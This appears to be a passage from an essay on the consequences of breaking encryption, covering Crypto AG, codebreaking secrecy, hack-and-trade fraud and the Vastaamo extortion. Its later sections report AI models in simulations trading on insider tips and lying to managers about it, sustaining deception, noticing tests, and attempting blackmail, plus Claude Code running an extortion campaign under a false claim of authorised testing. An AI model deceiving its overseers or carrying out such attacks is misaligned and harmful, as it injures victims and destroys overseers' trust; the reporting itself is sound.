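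A repeating stream has the same weakness as a reused nonce in AES-GCM. If the stream repeats after 1,000 characters, the machine encrypts the 1st and 1,001st characters of a message with the same value. An eavesdropper can compare the two and gradually work out the text by guessing common phrases.

Crypto AG released its first all-electronic machine, the H-460, in 1967, and the NSA had designed its inner workings. Miller reports that the rigged algorithms sometimes reduced months of codebreaking to seconds. The company also made secure versions for friendly governments.

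The agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them. Some of the company's engineers noticed them anyway, and two became convinced they could break one machine by comparing just 100 characters of ciphertext with the original message. In 1977, a former head of research told the Swiss federal police that foreign intelligence services owned the company and had ordered the weaknesses. The army's signals office didn't get a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later it could neither prove the claim nor rule it out. An AI model good at cryptanalysis might have settled the question sooner, and governments could use one to test the equipment they buy now.

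### Using a secret without revealing it

Suppose police learn from an encrypted message that a smuggler will land at a particular pier. If he told only one person, and only in that message, arresting him there suggests that the police can read his messages. They may then lose access to the rest of the gang's messages.

An internal NSA guide (2014) justifies keeping some of the agency's targets from 1945 to 1967 secret because, if those countries knew how well the agency had read their messages, they might start protecting similar systems that they still use.

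Governments have often dealt with this problem by inventing another source. In January 1917, Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the US entered the First World War. British codebreakers read it, but publishing it would have revealed to Germany that its code was broken, and to the Americans that Britain was tapping the US diplomatic cable that had carried it. The British therefore obtained the copy that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City, so it looked as though someone had stolen the telegram in Mexico. Newspapers printed it on 1 March, and the US declared war five weeks later.

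In the Second World War, the Allies used similar cover stories for Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted German messages. Before attacking a supply convoy that Ultra had revealed, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane over it, so that the crew would think the plane had found them. The Allies also strictly limited who could see the decrypted messages. The German military kept relying on its Enigma cipher machines until the end of the war.

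### The Berlin bombing and the arrested salesman

On 5 April 1986, a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American troops killed two US soldiers and a Turkish woman. Nine days later, President Ronald Reagan announced air strikes on Libya and called the evidence of its guilt "irrefutable". He revealed that the US had read Libya's messages when he said that the Libyan embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack a week in advance and had reported its success to Tripoli the next day.

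*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history that the NSA has since declassified, describes the consequences. On 18 April, Libya ordered some of its posts abroad to stop sending encrypted messages. The NSA's leaders were furious about the leaks and considered asking for the press to be prosecuted. They moved reports on terrorism into a new secrecy category called Spectre, which limited the reports to paper copies for people on a list. The State Department and the White House's national security staff complained that the reports now arrived too slowly, and the NSA had to relax the rules.

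Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto AG's machines. Iranian officials questioned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, in 1986 and arrested him on another visit in 1992. They held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. Buehler did not know that the machines were rigged. When he got home, he told Swiss journalists about his growing suspicions, and at least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, suspended or cancelled their contracts.

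Iran, however, started buying from the company again almost immediately. Argentina had also stayed a customer after it suspected in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. A mathematician who secretly worked for the agencies flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old voice scrambler, and the Argentines believed him. So exposing a source doesn't always destroy it. A customer may suspect its machines but have no proof, and replacing them in every embassy is expensive. Today's users may react faster if they can replace an algorithm with a software update, so an agency that can break a modern algorithm may have more reason to be careful.

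### Limits that AI could relax

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, so the operation revealed their secrets only indirectly, through messages from countries that dealt with them. If AI broke a widely used algorithm, a government could read messages from anyone who used it, whoever made their equipment. AI might also break some of the national ciphers that few outsiders have studied. There is no public evidence that AI has broken any full-strength cipher in use.

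The agencies also had more material than they could read. In the 1980s, the NSA began searching unencrypted messages for signs of foreign spies, but the volume overwhelmed its staff until the CIA, FBI and others told them what to look for. On 10 September 2001, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic that hinted at an event the next day, but didn't translate them until 12 September. A language model could translate such messages within seconds and, at the costs estimated earlier, read a billion emails for $50 million at most. But faster translation wouldn't have revealed where the attack would happen, because the messages didn't include a location.

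### Limits that would remain

AI can't decrypt a message that was never sent or never intercepted. Nigeria bought a large shipment of Crypto AG's machines, but two years later the agencies still had no intelligence from them. A company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their original packaging.

Messages may also not reveal what a government intends. In December 1980, Soviet forces seemed to be preparing to invade Poland. According to the NSA history, intercepted messages showed that the troops were getting ready but not that they had received final orders. A Polish colonel who was spying for the CIA reported that the invasion would start on 8 December. President Jimmy Carter issued a public warning and wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and no invasion came. The colonel said the invasion had been postponed, mainly because of the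 reaction abroad. The NSA's experts thought the preparations had been an exercise to put pressure on the Poles. Better translation or faster reading wouldn't have settled this, especially if, as the history suggests, the Soviet leadership itself was unsure what Brezhnev would do.

A warning is of little use if the right people don't see it or can't act on it. The CIA obtained the Polish government's plan for martial law in November 1981, but the White House learned from the press that martial law had begun. Before the Berlin bombing, the State Department told East Germany's envoy that Libyans were planning an attack in West Berlin and demanded that his government restrain them. The bomb went off nine days later. (The East Germans thought the US had a spy among the planners, but US officials later said there had been no human source.)

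Knowing what an opponent is saying also doesn't guarantee influence over them. After Iranian militants took 52 Americans hostage in 1979, Carter often called the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to his messages. Inman said the agency could answer about 85% of the time, because Iran and its intermediary, Algeria, used Crypto AG's machines. The hostages still spent 444 days in captivity.

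AI could make it harder to keep a break secret, because it would find more information worth acting on. Suppose each use has an independent 1% chance of exposing the break. The break would have about a 90% chance of staying secret through 10 uses, a 37% chance through 100, and about one chance in 23,000 through 1,000. Real uses aren't independent, and Iran and Argentina show that targets can explain away a lot of evidence. But if an agency let software freeze bank accounts or block shipments based on decrypted messages, the pattern could soon become obvious. AI could also help the agency find a plausible second source, such as a satellite photo, before it acted.

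### Keeping a break or repairing it

Crypto AG's owners could weaken other countries' machines without weakening their own. A government that found a practical break of AES or ML-KEM couldn't do this, because its own banks, hospitals and officials use the same algorithms. If the government kept the break secret, it could keep reading other people's messages, but a rival might independently find the same break and read the data of that government's citizens. Using the break only on the most important targets might reduce this risk but wouldn't eliminate it.

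Disclosure would let everyone move to safer encryption. The agency would gradually lose access to new messages, but it could still decrypt those it had already recorded. An agency with a large archive would therefore lose less by disclosing, but disclosure would also be less helpful to the people whose messages are in that archive.

A government can sometimes repair an algorithm without saying what was wrong. In the 1970s, IBM designed DES, the US encryption standard that preceded AES, to resist a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. At the NSA's request, IBM didn't explain this part of the design, and academic researchers didn't publish the method until around 1990. IBM could keep the reason secret because it made the change before DES became a standard. If an agency tells everyone to abandon an existing algorithm, people will wonder why, as they did after the US guidance on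 2 December.

The US government decides whether to tell vendors about software flaws or keep them secret through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw normally submits it to a board with members from intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the board decides not to tell the vendor, it reconsiders the decision each year.

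Supporters of this process say that some flaws are worth keeping secret, because a flaw might help prevent a terrorist attack and foreign governments won't disclose theirs in return. The board also gives a say to departments that focus mainly on defence, which they wouldn't have if the NSA decided alone.

Critics point out that outsiders can't check the decisions, that the rules allow exceptions, and that the NSA runs the board's secretariat despite its interest in keeping flaws secret. Flaws the NSA keeps secret may also leak. The agency reportedly used one Windows flaw for years before warning Microsoft in early 2017. Microsoft released a patch in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, criminals or spies used the tool to spread malicious software called WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries,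 including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch.

If AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw, it strengthens the case for disclosure. A flaw that outsiders have a 5% chance of finding each year has a 77% chance of staying secret for five years. If they have a 50% chance each year, that falls to 3%. There is already some evidence that AI has this effect, since AISLE and Anthropic found the same flaw in OpenSSL and two AI-assisted attacks on HAWK appeared within weeks of each other. But a break of a major algorithm would be harder to disclose safely than a software flaw, because no single vendor could fix it and everyone still using the algorithm would be exposed until they replaced it.

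### Allies, negotiations and crises

The CIA and the BND often argued about whom to spy on. The Americans wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone, including NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. After Buehler's arrest, the Germans feared that exposure would cause outrage in Europe. In 1993 they agreed to sell their share to the CIA for $17 million, and they then lost access to the intelligence. One German officer wondered whether his country was still among the few whose messages the Americans didn't read. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that US agencies had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

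Switzerland also benefited from the spying. Its foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG. It began collecting technical details so that it could read messages from the weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent. GPDel concluded that Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for the company's activities, and criticised the service for not telling any defence minister until 2019. Swissinfo reports that the intercepted messages helped Switzerland during a hostage affair in Libya. A government that would object to such spying may still find the results too useful to give up.

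In a negotiation, reading the other side's instructions can reveal how far it will compromise. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921, Japan publicly asked for seven large warships for every ten American ones. American codebreakers learned that its delegates had permission to accept six, so the US held out for six and got it. One of the codebreakers, Herbert Yardley, revealed this in a book ten years later, and Japan improved its codes. The NSA also read Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo during the Camp David peace talks with Israel in 1978, but Miller doesn't say whether this affected the agreement. If AI made such access common, negotiators might put less in writing or distrust any proposal that closely matched their private limits.

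Reading an enemy's messages could calm a military crisis or make it worse. If the NSA was right about Poland, intercepted messages gave some reassurance that an invasion wasn't imminent. The NSA history says that KGB chief Yuri Andropov apparently believed the US had decided to launch a nuclear first strike, and in 1981 he began a worldwide search for evidence of the plan. The scare peaked in 1983. Access to American orders might have calmed him, because there was no such plan. But a government that suddenly suspects an enemy can read its military orders might fear losing its weapons to an attack before it could use them. It might then cut off communications or give local commanders more freedom to fire, even if nobody has broken its encryption.

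## Trading on stolen company news

A trader who acts on a company's secrets can reveal where the information came from, as can a government that acts on another country's messages. Lawyers call such secrets material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that would move a security's price if people knew them. A typical example is a company's quarterly profit, which may be worth a fortune to a trader until the company announces it the next morning.

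US authorities have brought cases against three groups that stole unpublished earnings reports on a large scale. The thieves used stolen logins and flaws in websites, so they didn't need to break encryption. But their profits give a fair idea of how much someone could make by trading on decrypted company email.

### The newswires

Companies send press releases to newswires, which publish them at an agreed time. Between February 2010 and August 2015, hackers in Ukraine broke into Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire, the three largest newswires. They stole more than 150,000 releases, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New York jury convicts two men for trading on hacked press releases* (2018).

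The hackers put the releases on a server that traders could reach, and the traders sent back lists of companies whose releases they wanted. They often had only a few hours between a release's arrival at the newswire and its publication. On 1 May 2013 they had 36 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) alleges that traders began selling one company's shares short 10 minutes after the company sent in a release lowering its forecasts, and that they made $511,000. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.)

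Vitaly Korchevsky, a former Morgan Stanley vice president, made a net profit of about $15 million, a return of 1,660%. *United States v. Khalupsky*, a 2021 appeal ruling published by FindLaw, describes how he depended on the stolen releases. The middlemen who supplied him had opened extra brokerage accounts to hide some of the profits from the hackers. The hackers became suspicious and cut the middlemen off in early 2014, and Korchevsky's profits plummeted until the middlemen found another hacker.

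The SEC says everyone it sued made more than $100 million in illegal profits in total. Prosecutors say the smaller network they charged made more than $30 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Hedge Fund Manager Sentenced to 60 Months’ Imprisonment*.

Regulators caught the traders partly by writing programs to look for suspicious trades made before company announcements. The traders had spread their trades over many accounts, but the owners turned out to be relatives and friends (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2026, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades*). The arrest of one of the hackers in Mexico also helped. A judge sentenced Korchevsky to five years in prison and another trader, Vladislav Khalupsky, to four. Three of the nine people facing criminal charges in the case were still at large in March 2019.

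### The SEC's own database

One of the newswire hackers, Oleksandr Ieremenko, allegedly went on to break into EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports with the SEC. Companies can send a test filing first to check that EDGAR will accept it, and some put their real, unpublished results in these tests.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, the hackers got in with deceptive emails, malicious software and requests that made the server send private files. They copied thousands of test filings to a server in Lithuania. On 19 May 2016, a company uploaded one at 3:32 p.m., and the hackers had it six minutes later. A trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares between 3:42 and 3:59. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings, and the trader sold the shares over the next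 day for a profit of more than $270,000, or about 11%.

According to the SEC (2019), the group traded on 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. That is about $26,000 per release, so the trade in May was far more profitable than average. The SEC's staff found the group by looking for what the successful trades had in common.

Porter (2019) reported in *Two charged with hacking SEC computers in trading scheme* that Ieremenko and a second man, Artem Radchenko, were fugitives when prosecutors announced the charges. Two traders accused of making nearly $2 million agreed to pay a combined $425,000 to settle the SEC's civil suit, according to Law360's *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ieremenko et al* (2019).

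### Vladislav Klyushin

Many companies pay a filing agent to prepare and submit their reports. Vladislav Klyushin owned a Moscow company, M-13, that tested other organisations' computer security. Between January 2018 and September 2020, he and his associates used stolen employee passwords to get into the computer networks of two American filing agents and read earnings reports from hundreds of companies, including Tesla and Snap.

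They traded around the time of more than 2,000 earnings announcements and turned roughly $9 million into close to $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*. Over the same period they lost close to $10 million on trades unrelated to earnings, so their success evidently didn't come from skill at picking shares.

Prosecutors relied heavily on statistics. The two hacked agents had submitted the filings for more than 97% of the announcements on which the group traded. An honest investor has no reason to care which agent a company uses. If, for illustration, the two agents had handled half of all filings, someone choosing companies at random would pick 20 of their clients in a row about once in a million attempts. A trial witness put the odds of the group's actual pattern arising by chance at less than one in a trillion.

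Swiss police arrested Klyushin in March 2021. An American judge later sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $34 million. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, after receiving a conditional commutation. His four alleged associates were still at large when he was sentenced. One of them, Ivan Ermakov, also faces charges over his alleged role in the hacking that targeted the 2016 US election. If the charges are true, someone with the skills to spy for a government also used them to make money.

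### How much of the news reached prices early

Three finance researchers, Pat Akey, Vincent Grégoire and Charles Martineau, studied the newswire thefts. Research on insider trading usually covers only the people who were caught and the trades they made, but court documents from the newswire cases also showed what the hackers could have read and when.

The researchers collected about 44,000 earnings announcements that companies had published through the three newswires between 2010 and 2015. The hackers could read Marketwired's releases from the start of 2010 to the end of 2013, PR Newswire's on and off from 2010 to 2012, and Business Wire's for half of 2015. Companies typically use only one newswire, so the researchers could compare quarters when a company's results were exposed to the hackers with quarters when the same company's results were not.

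For each announcement, the researchers calculated the "surprise", which is the actual earnings per share minus the analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price. If analysts expect $1.00, the company earns $1.20 and a share costs $40, the surprise is 0.5%. They then measured how far the price moved between the market's close and the next morning's opening. In normal periods, a surprise of that size moved the price by about 0.72% on average. When the hackers had access, it moved the price by only about 0.60%, because some of the news was already in the price.

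The estimated reduction ranges from 15% to 17%, depending on the version of the calculation. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019), an earlier draft of the study, gives good evidence that the hackers caused it. Exposed companies' share prices drifted in the direction the news would push them on the afternoon before the announcement, but not in the morning, when most companies hadn't yet uploaded their releases. By the end of the next day, the prices of exposed and unexposed companies had moved equally far.

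The 15% is an average over every exposed announcement, including many on which the hackers probably never traded. For the trades in the SEC's cases, the price reflected as much as half of the news before the announcement. That figure may be too high for a typical trade, since the SEC presumably chose the clearest cases.

In two trades that the researchers examined minute by minute, total trading rose by more than the prosecuted traders' own trades could account for. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* suggests that high-frequency traders who knew nothing about the theft noticed the unusual buying or selling and copied it, though it calls this evidence "somewhat speculative". If they did, a trader with secret information would have less time to use it before others moved the price.

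### What one early draft is worth

Suppose someone decrypts a company's email and reads its earnings draft a day before publication. Investors trade $20 million of the company's shares on a normal day. The draft shows higher profits than analysts expect, and the trader thinks there is a 75% chance that the price will rise by 8%. But there is a 25% chance that it will fall by 8%, perhaps because investors were hoping for even more. The expected gain is therefore

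0.75 × 8% − 0.25 × 8% = 4%

The trader's buying also pushes up the price. A common rule of thumb is that this extra cost grows with the square root of the trader's share of the day's trading. The table uses an assumed extra cost of 3% for a trader who buys as much as the whole market normally trades in a day, and it excludes fees.

| Amount bought | Share of a normal day's trading | Extra cost | Expected gain after cost | Expected profit |
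|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 3.7% | $7,400 |
| $800,000 | 4% | 0.6% | 3.4% | $27,200 |
| $5 million | 25% | 1.5% | 2.5% | $125,000 |
| $20 million | 100% | 3% | 1% | $200,000 |

The last trader invests 100 times as much as the first but expects only 27 times the profit. The expected profit peaks at about $211,000, on a purchase of about $16 million. Such a large purchase would also attract attention.

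Larger surprises are worth much more. Shares in Align Technology traded below $46 on 17 October 2013, when the newswire traders bought them, and closed at $57.98 the next day. The hackers also preferred companies followed by many analysts and with low trading costs, and releases whose text was as encouraging or discouraging as the numbers. *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022) used machine learning to measure the tone of the text. An attacker could use a language model to do this. If an average release has 2,000 tokens, processing all 150,000 releases would cost $300 at $1 per million tokens.

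### Why more secrets don't mean proportionally more profit

Most secrets aren't worth trading on. The $100 million in profits that the SEC alleged comes to less than $700 for each release stolen from the newswires. Many releases weren't about earnings, and many of the earnings reports would have contained no surprise. Someone with a billion decrypted emails would find the same earnings results in hundreds of them, and the extra copies would add no profit.

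The number of companies also limits the profit. The researchers began with about 63,000 earnings announcements by US-listed companies over six years, or roughly 10,500 a year. Klyushin's group made about $46,500 per announcement after its other losses. At that rate, someone who read every announcement early would make about $490 million a year. This is probably an overestimate, because the group could choose only the most promising reports. Even $490 million a year would be a minor sum for a large government, though enormous for a criminal group.

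Companies also tend to report in the same few weeks of each quarter, so the trader would need enough money to bet on many of them at once. Old recordings of encrypted traffic wouldn't help, because an earnings draft is worthless to a trader once the results are public.

The risk of detection grows with every trade. An honest trader who is right half the time has about a one in 48 chance of being right on at least 15 of 20 trades, so such a record would hardly stand out among thousands of traders. The chance of being right on at least 75 of 100 is about one in 3.5 million. A careful thief could deliberately lose money on some trades, but that would reduce the profit.

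Decrypted email would contain more than earnings news. A planned takeover can raise a company's share price far more than a good quarter does. Someone who knew a central bank's decision in advance could trade in currency markets, where trillions of dollars change hands each day and even a very large order has little effect on the price. The three prosecuted schemes are little guide to how much those secrets would be worth.

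### The law on outsiders who steal information

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits "deceptive" conduct in connection with buying or selling securities, but US law has no general ban on trading with better information than other people have. Courts traditionally applied Section 10(b) to company insiders and to people who betray a client's trust, such as lawyers. In July 2026, for example, prosecutors announced a 27-month sentence for an employee of a filing agent who had traded on draft filings from 13 companies (Willkie, *Former securities filing employee sentenced to 27 months in prison*, 2026). It was unclear whether the law applied to hackers, because they have betrayed nobody's trust.

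The leading case concerns Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian who deposited $42,500 with an online broker in October 2007. At 2:15 p.m. on 17 October, a hacker stole IMS Health's unpublished earnings from another firm's server. From 2:52, Dorozhko spent almost his whole deposit on IMS put options, which would pay off only if the shares fell sharply within days. His purchases equalled about 90% of all the IMS put options bought in the previous six weeks. The shares fell by about 28% the next morning, and he sold the options within six minutes for a profit of $286,457. His broker noticed and told the SEC, which accused him of being the hacker.

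A district court refused to freeze the money because Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS or its investors. On appeal, the Second Circuit disagreed in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). It held that staying silent is fraud only if the person had a duty to speak, but that lying can be fraud without such a duty. A hacker who pretends to be an authorised user is therefore being deceptive. The court was less sure about a hacker who exploits a weakness in computer code, which it said might be "mere theft".

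The same court applied this to the newswire hacks in 2021. The hackers first broke into Marketwired with SQL injection, which sends commands to a database through a website. They then logged in with employees' stolen passwords. The court held that each login was deceptive, so it didn't need to decide whether SQL injection alone would have been deceptive.

An eavesdropper who copies encrypted traffic and decrypts it might not deceive anyone, because they don't log in or pretend to be someone else. Under the reasoning in Dorozhko's case, trading on what they read might be theft rather than securities fraud. But if they used a decrypted password to log in to the company's mail server, or a forged certificate to impersonate it, they would be misrepresenting who they were, much as the newswire hackers did.

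Prosecutors could still use other laws in the first case, such as those against wiretapping. European Union law is simpler because it covers anyone who trades on what they know, or ought to know, is inside information, however they obtained it. In practice, arresting the trader may be harder than finding a law to charge them under.

### An AI system that trades

The newswire hackers sold their information to more than 100 people, any of whom might have talked or cheated them. An AI system could read the drafts, choose the trades and place the orders, so a thief would need fewer accomplices. It could also have traded for almost all of the 36 minutes in May 2013. But somebody would still have to provide money and brokerage accounts, and regulators could compare the trades with the company's announcements.

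An AI system might also trade on secrets without its owner's approval. In November 2023, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, published a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed investments for an invented company. The model's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. GPT-4 looked for safe trades but found none, and a colleague predicted a difficult quarter. Then another trader told it about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

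GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. When it reported to its manager, it usually gave a false reason, such as market trends, though nobody had told it to lie. It mostly kept to that story when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. It traded less often when it was under less pressure or had clearer instructions not to break the law.

This was one artificial situation, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but later experiments tested similar behaviour in other situations. In 2024, researchers at the Bank of Italy asked several models to play the head of a financial company and decide whether to use customers' money to pay its debts. Some models were much more willing than others. In Apollo's tests that December, once OpenAI's o1 had begun to deceive, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

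Training can make such behaviour much less common. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that they had trained the model o3 to think about rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes behaved better because they realised they were being tested, so the true improvement may be smaller. Such training also wouldn't stop a thief who gave a well-behaved model stolen drafts and told it that the company had already published them.

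### Who pays for it

At Klyushin's sentencing, a prosecutor said that his gains "came out of other investors' pockets", according to Arab News' *Russian businessman gets 9 years in US prison for hack-and-trade scheme* (2023). Some of those investors would have traded that day anyway but got a worse price. Others were dealers who constantly offer to buy and sell shares and can pass their losses on to everyone.

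Suppose a dealer sells shares at $100, and one buyer in 100 has read a draft and knows they will be worth $108 tomorrow. The dealer loses $8 to that buyer and must charge every buyer about 8 cents more to break even. If one buyer in ten has read the draft, the extra charge rises to 80 cents. Some ordinary investors might then stop trading, which would raise the proportion of informed buyers and force the dealer to charge even more. With fewer people trading, each order would also move the price more.

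The newswire hackers had a small effect of this kind. Akey and colleagues found that trading costs rose when the hackers had access, but only by about 3% of the normal variation between announcements. Investors didn't leave the market, and most didn't know about the theft until 2015. A trader who could read most companies' email could do more damage, especially if investors came to believe that someone always knew the results first.

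Some economists defend insider trading because it makes prices accurate sooner. In this case, prices included about 15% of the news a few hours early, and that benefit hardly seems worth $100 million to anyone but the traders.

Companies can reduce the losses by sending results to a newswire minutes before publication instead of hours, which gives thieves less time, and by using invented numbers in test filings. Neither measure would protect the drafts that executives, lawyers and accountants email each other for weeks beforehand, and someone who could decrypt those emails wouldn't need to break into a newswire.

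The holder of such a break would have to decide how much profit to seek. Unlike a thief with a stolen cryptocurrency key, a trader leaves a record with a broker and has to keep trading to make more money. A government might consider a few hundred million dollars a year too little to justify the risk of exposing a source of military intelligence, but its employees might be tempted to trade for themselves. A criminal group with no other use for the secrets would have less reason to hold back. Someone who wanted a single large profit could also bet against the shares of vulnerable companies and then reveal the break, or start a rumour of one.

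## Blackmail and leaks of private records

A blackmailer has to tell the victim about the stolen records, and someone who leaks a politician's emails wants the public to read them, whereas someone who trades on a stolen earnings report hopes that nobody finds out. Criminals have used stolen records against psychotherapy patients and businesses, and US intelligence agencies say Russia used them against an American political party. In simulations, AI models have also tried blackmail to further their own goals.

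Nobody broke any encryption in these cases. The thieves found unencrypted data or got in using passwords and software flaws, and the AI models had permission to read the email they used. The cases are still useful evidence, because a patient has as much to fear from a stranger who decrypted her therapy notes as from one who found them unencrypted. They are a poorer guide to scale, because a thief who breaks into one clinic gets only that clinic's records, while someone who could decrypt recorded traffic might get secrets from thousands of organisations, none of which would have a break-in to discover.

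### The Vastaamo patients

Vastaamo was a Finnish company that ran 25 psychotherapy centres and treated some patients from the public health system. In November 2018, an intruder copied its patient database. The intruder needed someone else's username but no password to get in, according to Demokraatti's *Aleksanteri Kivimäelle liki seitsemän vuotta vankeutta* (2026). A court later found that Vastaamo had stored personal details and notes of visits in plain text without adequate encryption, as MTV Uutiset's *Hovioikeus antaa tänään tuomionsa Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-syytteistä* reports.

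The records stolen from Vastaamo included names, home addresses, social security numbers and therapists' notes, some of which mentioned affairs or suicide attempts. A blackmailer contacted the company in September 2020, nearly two years after the theft, and demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about €450,000. When the company didn't pay, the blackmailer published the notes of at least 300 patients, including politicians and police officers.

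The blackmailer then emailed roughly 30,000 patients and demanded €200 from each, or €500 from anyone who didn't pay within 24 hours. Vastaamo had said about 36,000 patients were affected. A court found that the details of about 33,000 people eventually appeared online.

In April 2024, a district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who already had a record of computer crime, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. An appeal court raised this to six years and 11 months in February 2026, one month short of the maximum. He denied all the charges. Demokraatti's *Korkein oikeus* (2026) reports that in July the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which made the sentence final. But the appeal court had released him while he waited for its verdict, and the police were looking for him. His lawyer thought he was abroad.

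The convictions suggest that hardly anyone paid. They cover 20 completed extortions and 20,746 attempts, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen*. If each completed extortion was a patient paying the sum demanded, about one in 1,000 paid, and the blackmailer collected €4,000 to €10,000 in total. Others may have paid without telling the police.

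The harm was out of all proportion to that income. More than 22,600 victims turned to Victim Support Finland, which counsels victims of crime. The appeal court heard from some of them and considered their suffering when it set the sentence. Lawyers for the victims said some people had only recently found the strength to ask for compensation, more than five years after the threats. In June 2026, an insurance court increased 11 victims' compensation for suffering, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026). The government sped up a law that lets people change their identity numbers after a serious breach, but a new number does not make the leaked therapy notes private again.

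Vastaamo dismissed its chief executive within days of announcing the breach and went bankrupt in February 2021. Finland's data protection authority fined the company €608,000 that December. A court gave the former chief executive a suspended sentence for failing to encrypt the records, but the appeal court acquitted him in December 2025. The appeal court held that neither EU data protection law nor Finnish health law had required him to encrypt them.

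### An extortion campaign run with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, as ransomware does.

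The human chose the goal and wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude, describing preferred attack methods, setting priorities among targets and falsely claiming that the work was authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also sorted the stolen data, which included patient records, bank details and restricted documents from a defence contractor.

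More unusually, Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted exact figures from their accounts and mentioned regulations they might have broken. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, though a few demands may have been higher. If all 17 had paid a sum in that range, the criminal would have made between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

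Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared ways of making money from each victim. One illustrative plan lists four options: blackmailing the organisation, selling its data, threatening its largest donors individually, or starting with the organisation and falling back on the other options.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The Japan Times (2025) attributes the number of victims and the size of the demands to the company. Anthropic didn't name the victims or say whether any paid, and the ransom notes and plans it published are simulated examples, so outsiders can't examine the originals. Even if the case was embarrassing, Anthropic had some reason to disclose it, because the disclosure also shows that the company watches for misuse and that its product is capable.

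How much Claude decided for itself is the hardest thing to check. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might have taken a team. But the criminal's instructions covered the attack in detail, and it would take the full record of the conversations to tell how often Claude made a real choice rather than following them. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a tool to detect similar activity, but this wouldn't help against a criminal who ran a free model on private hardware.

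### The Democratic Party's emails

In June 2016, the security company CrowdStrike reported that two groups had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. In July, PolitiFact wrote that CrowdStrike and many others believed both groups were Russian intelligence agencies. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released the committee's emails on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. The emails showed that some staff favoured Hillary Clinton over her rival Bernie Sanders, and the committee's chair announced her resignation two days later.

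On 7 October, WikiLeaks began publishing emails from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. The hackers had obtained his password with a fake security warning. In 2018, US prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers, none of whom has stood trial. One of them was Ivan Ermakov, Vladislav Klyushin's alleged associate in the trading scheme.

WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange said the site published the DNC emails when it expected readers to be most interested. Two Clemson University professors found that Russian-linked Twitter accounts reposted messages from about 4,000 users at both political extremes on 6 October, the day before the first Podesta emails came out (Christian Science Monitor, *Study links Russian tweets to release of hacked emails*). They argue that the reposts made those users more likely to be online and ready to express outrage the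 next day.

Nobody knows whether the leaks changed the result of the election. The Dispatch cites surveys in which 6% to 12% of Sanders's primary voters went on to vote for Donald Trump. Sanders received about 13 million votes, so that would be 800,000 to 1.6 million people. But some of them would have rejected Clinton anyway, and the surveys can't show how many changed their minds because of the emails.

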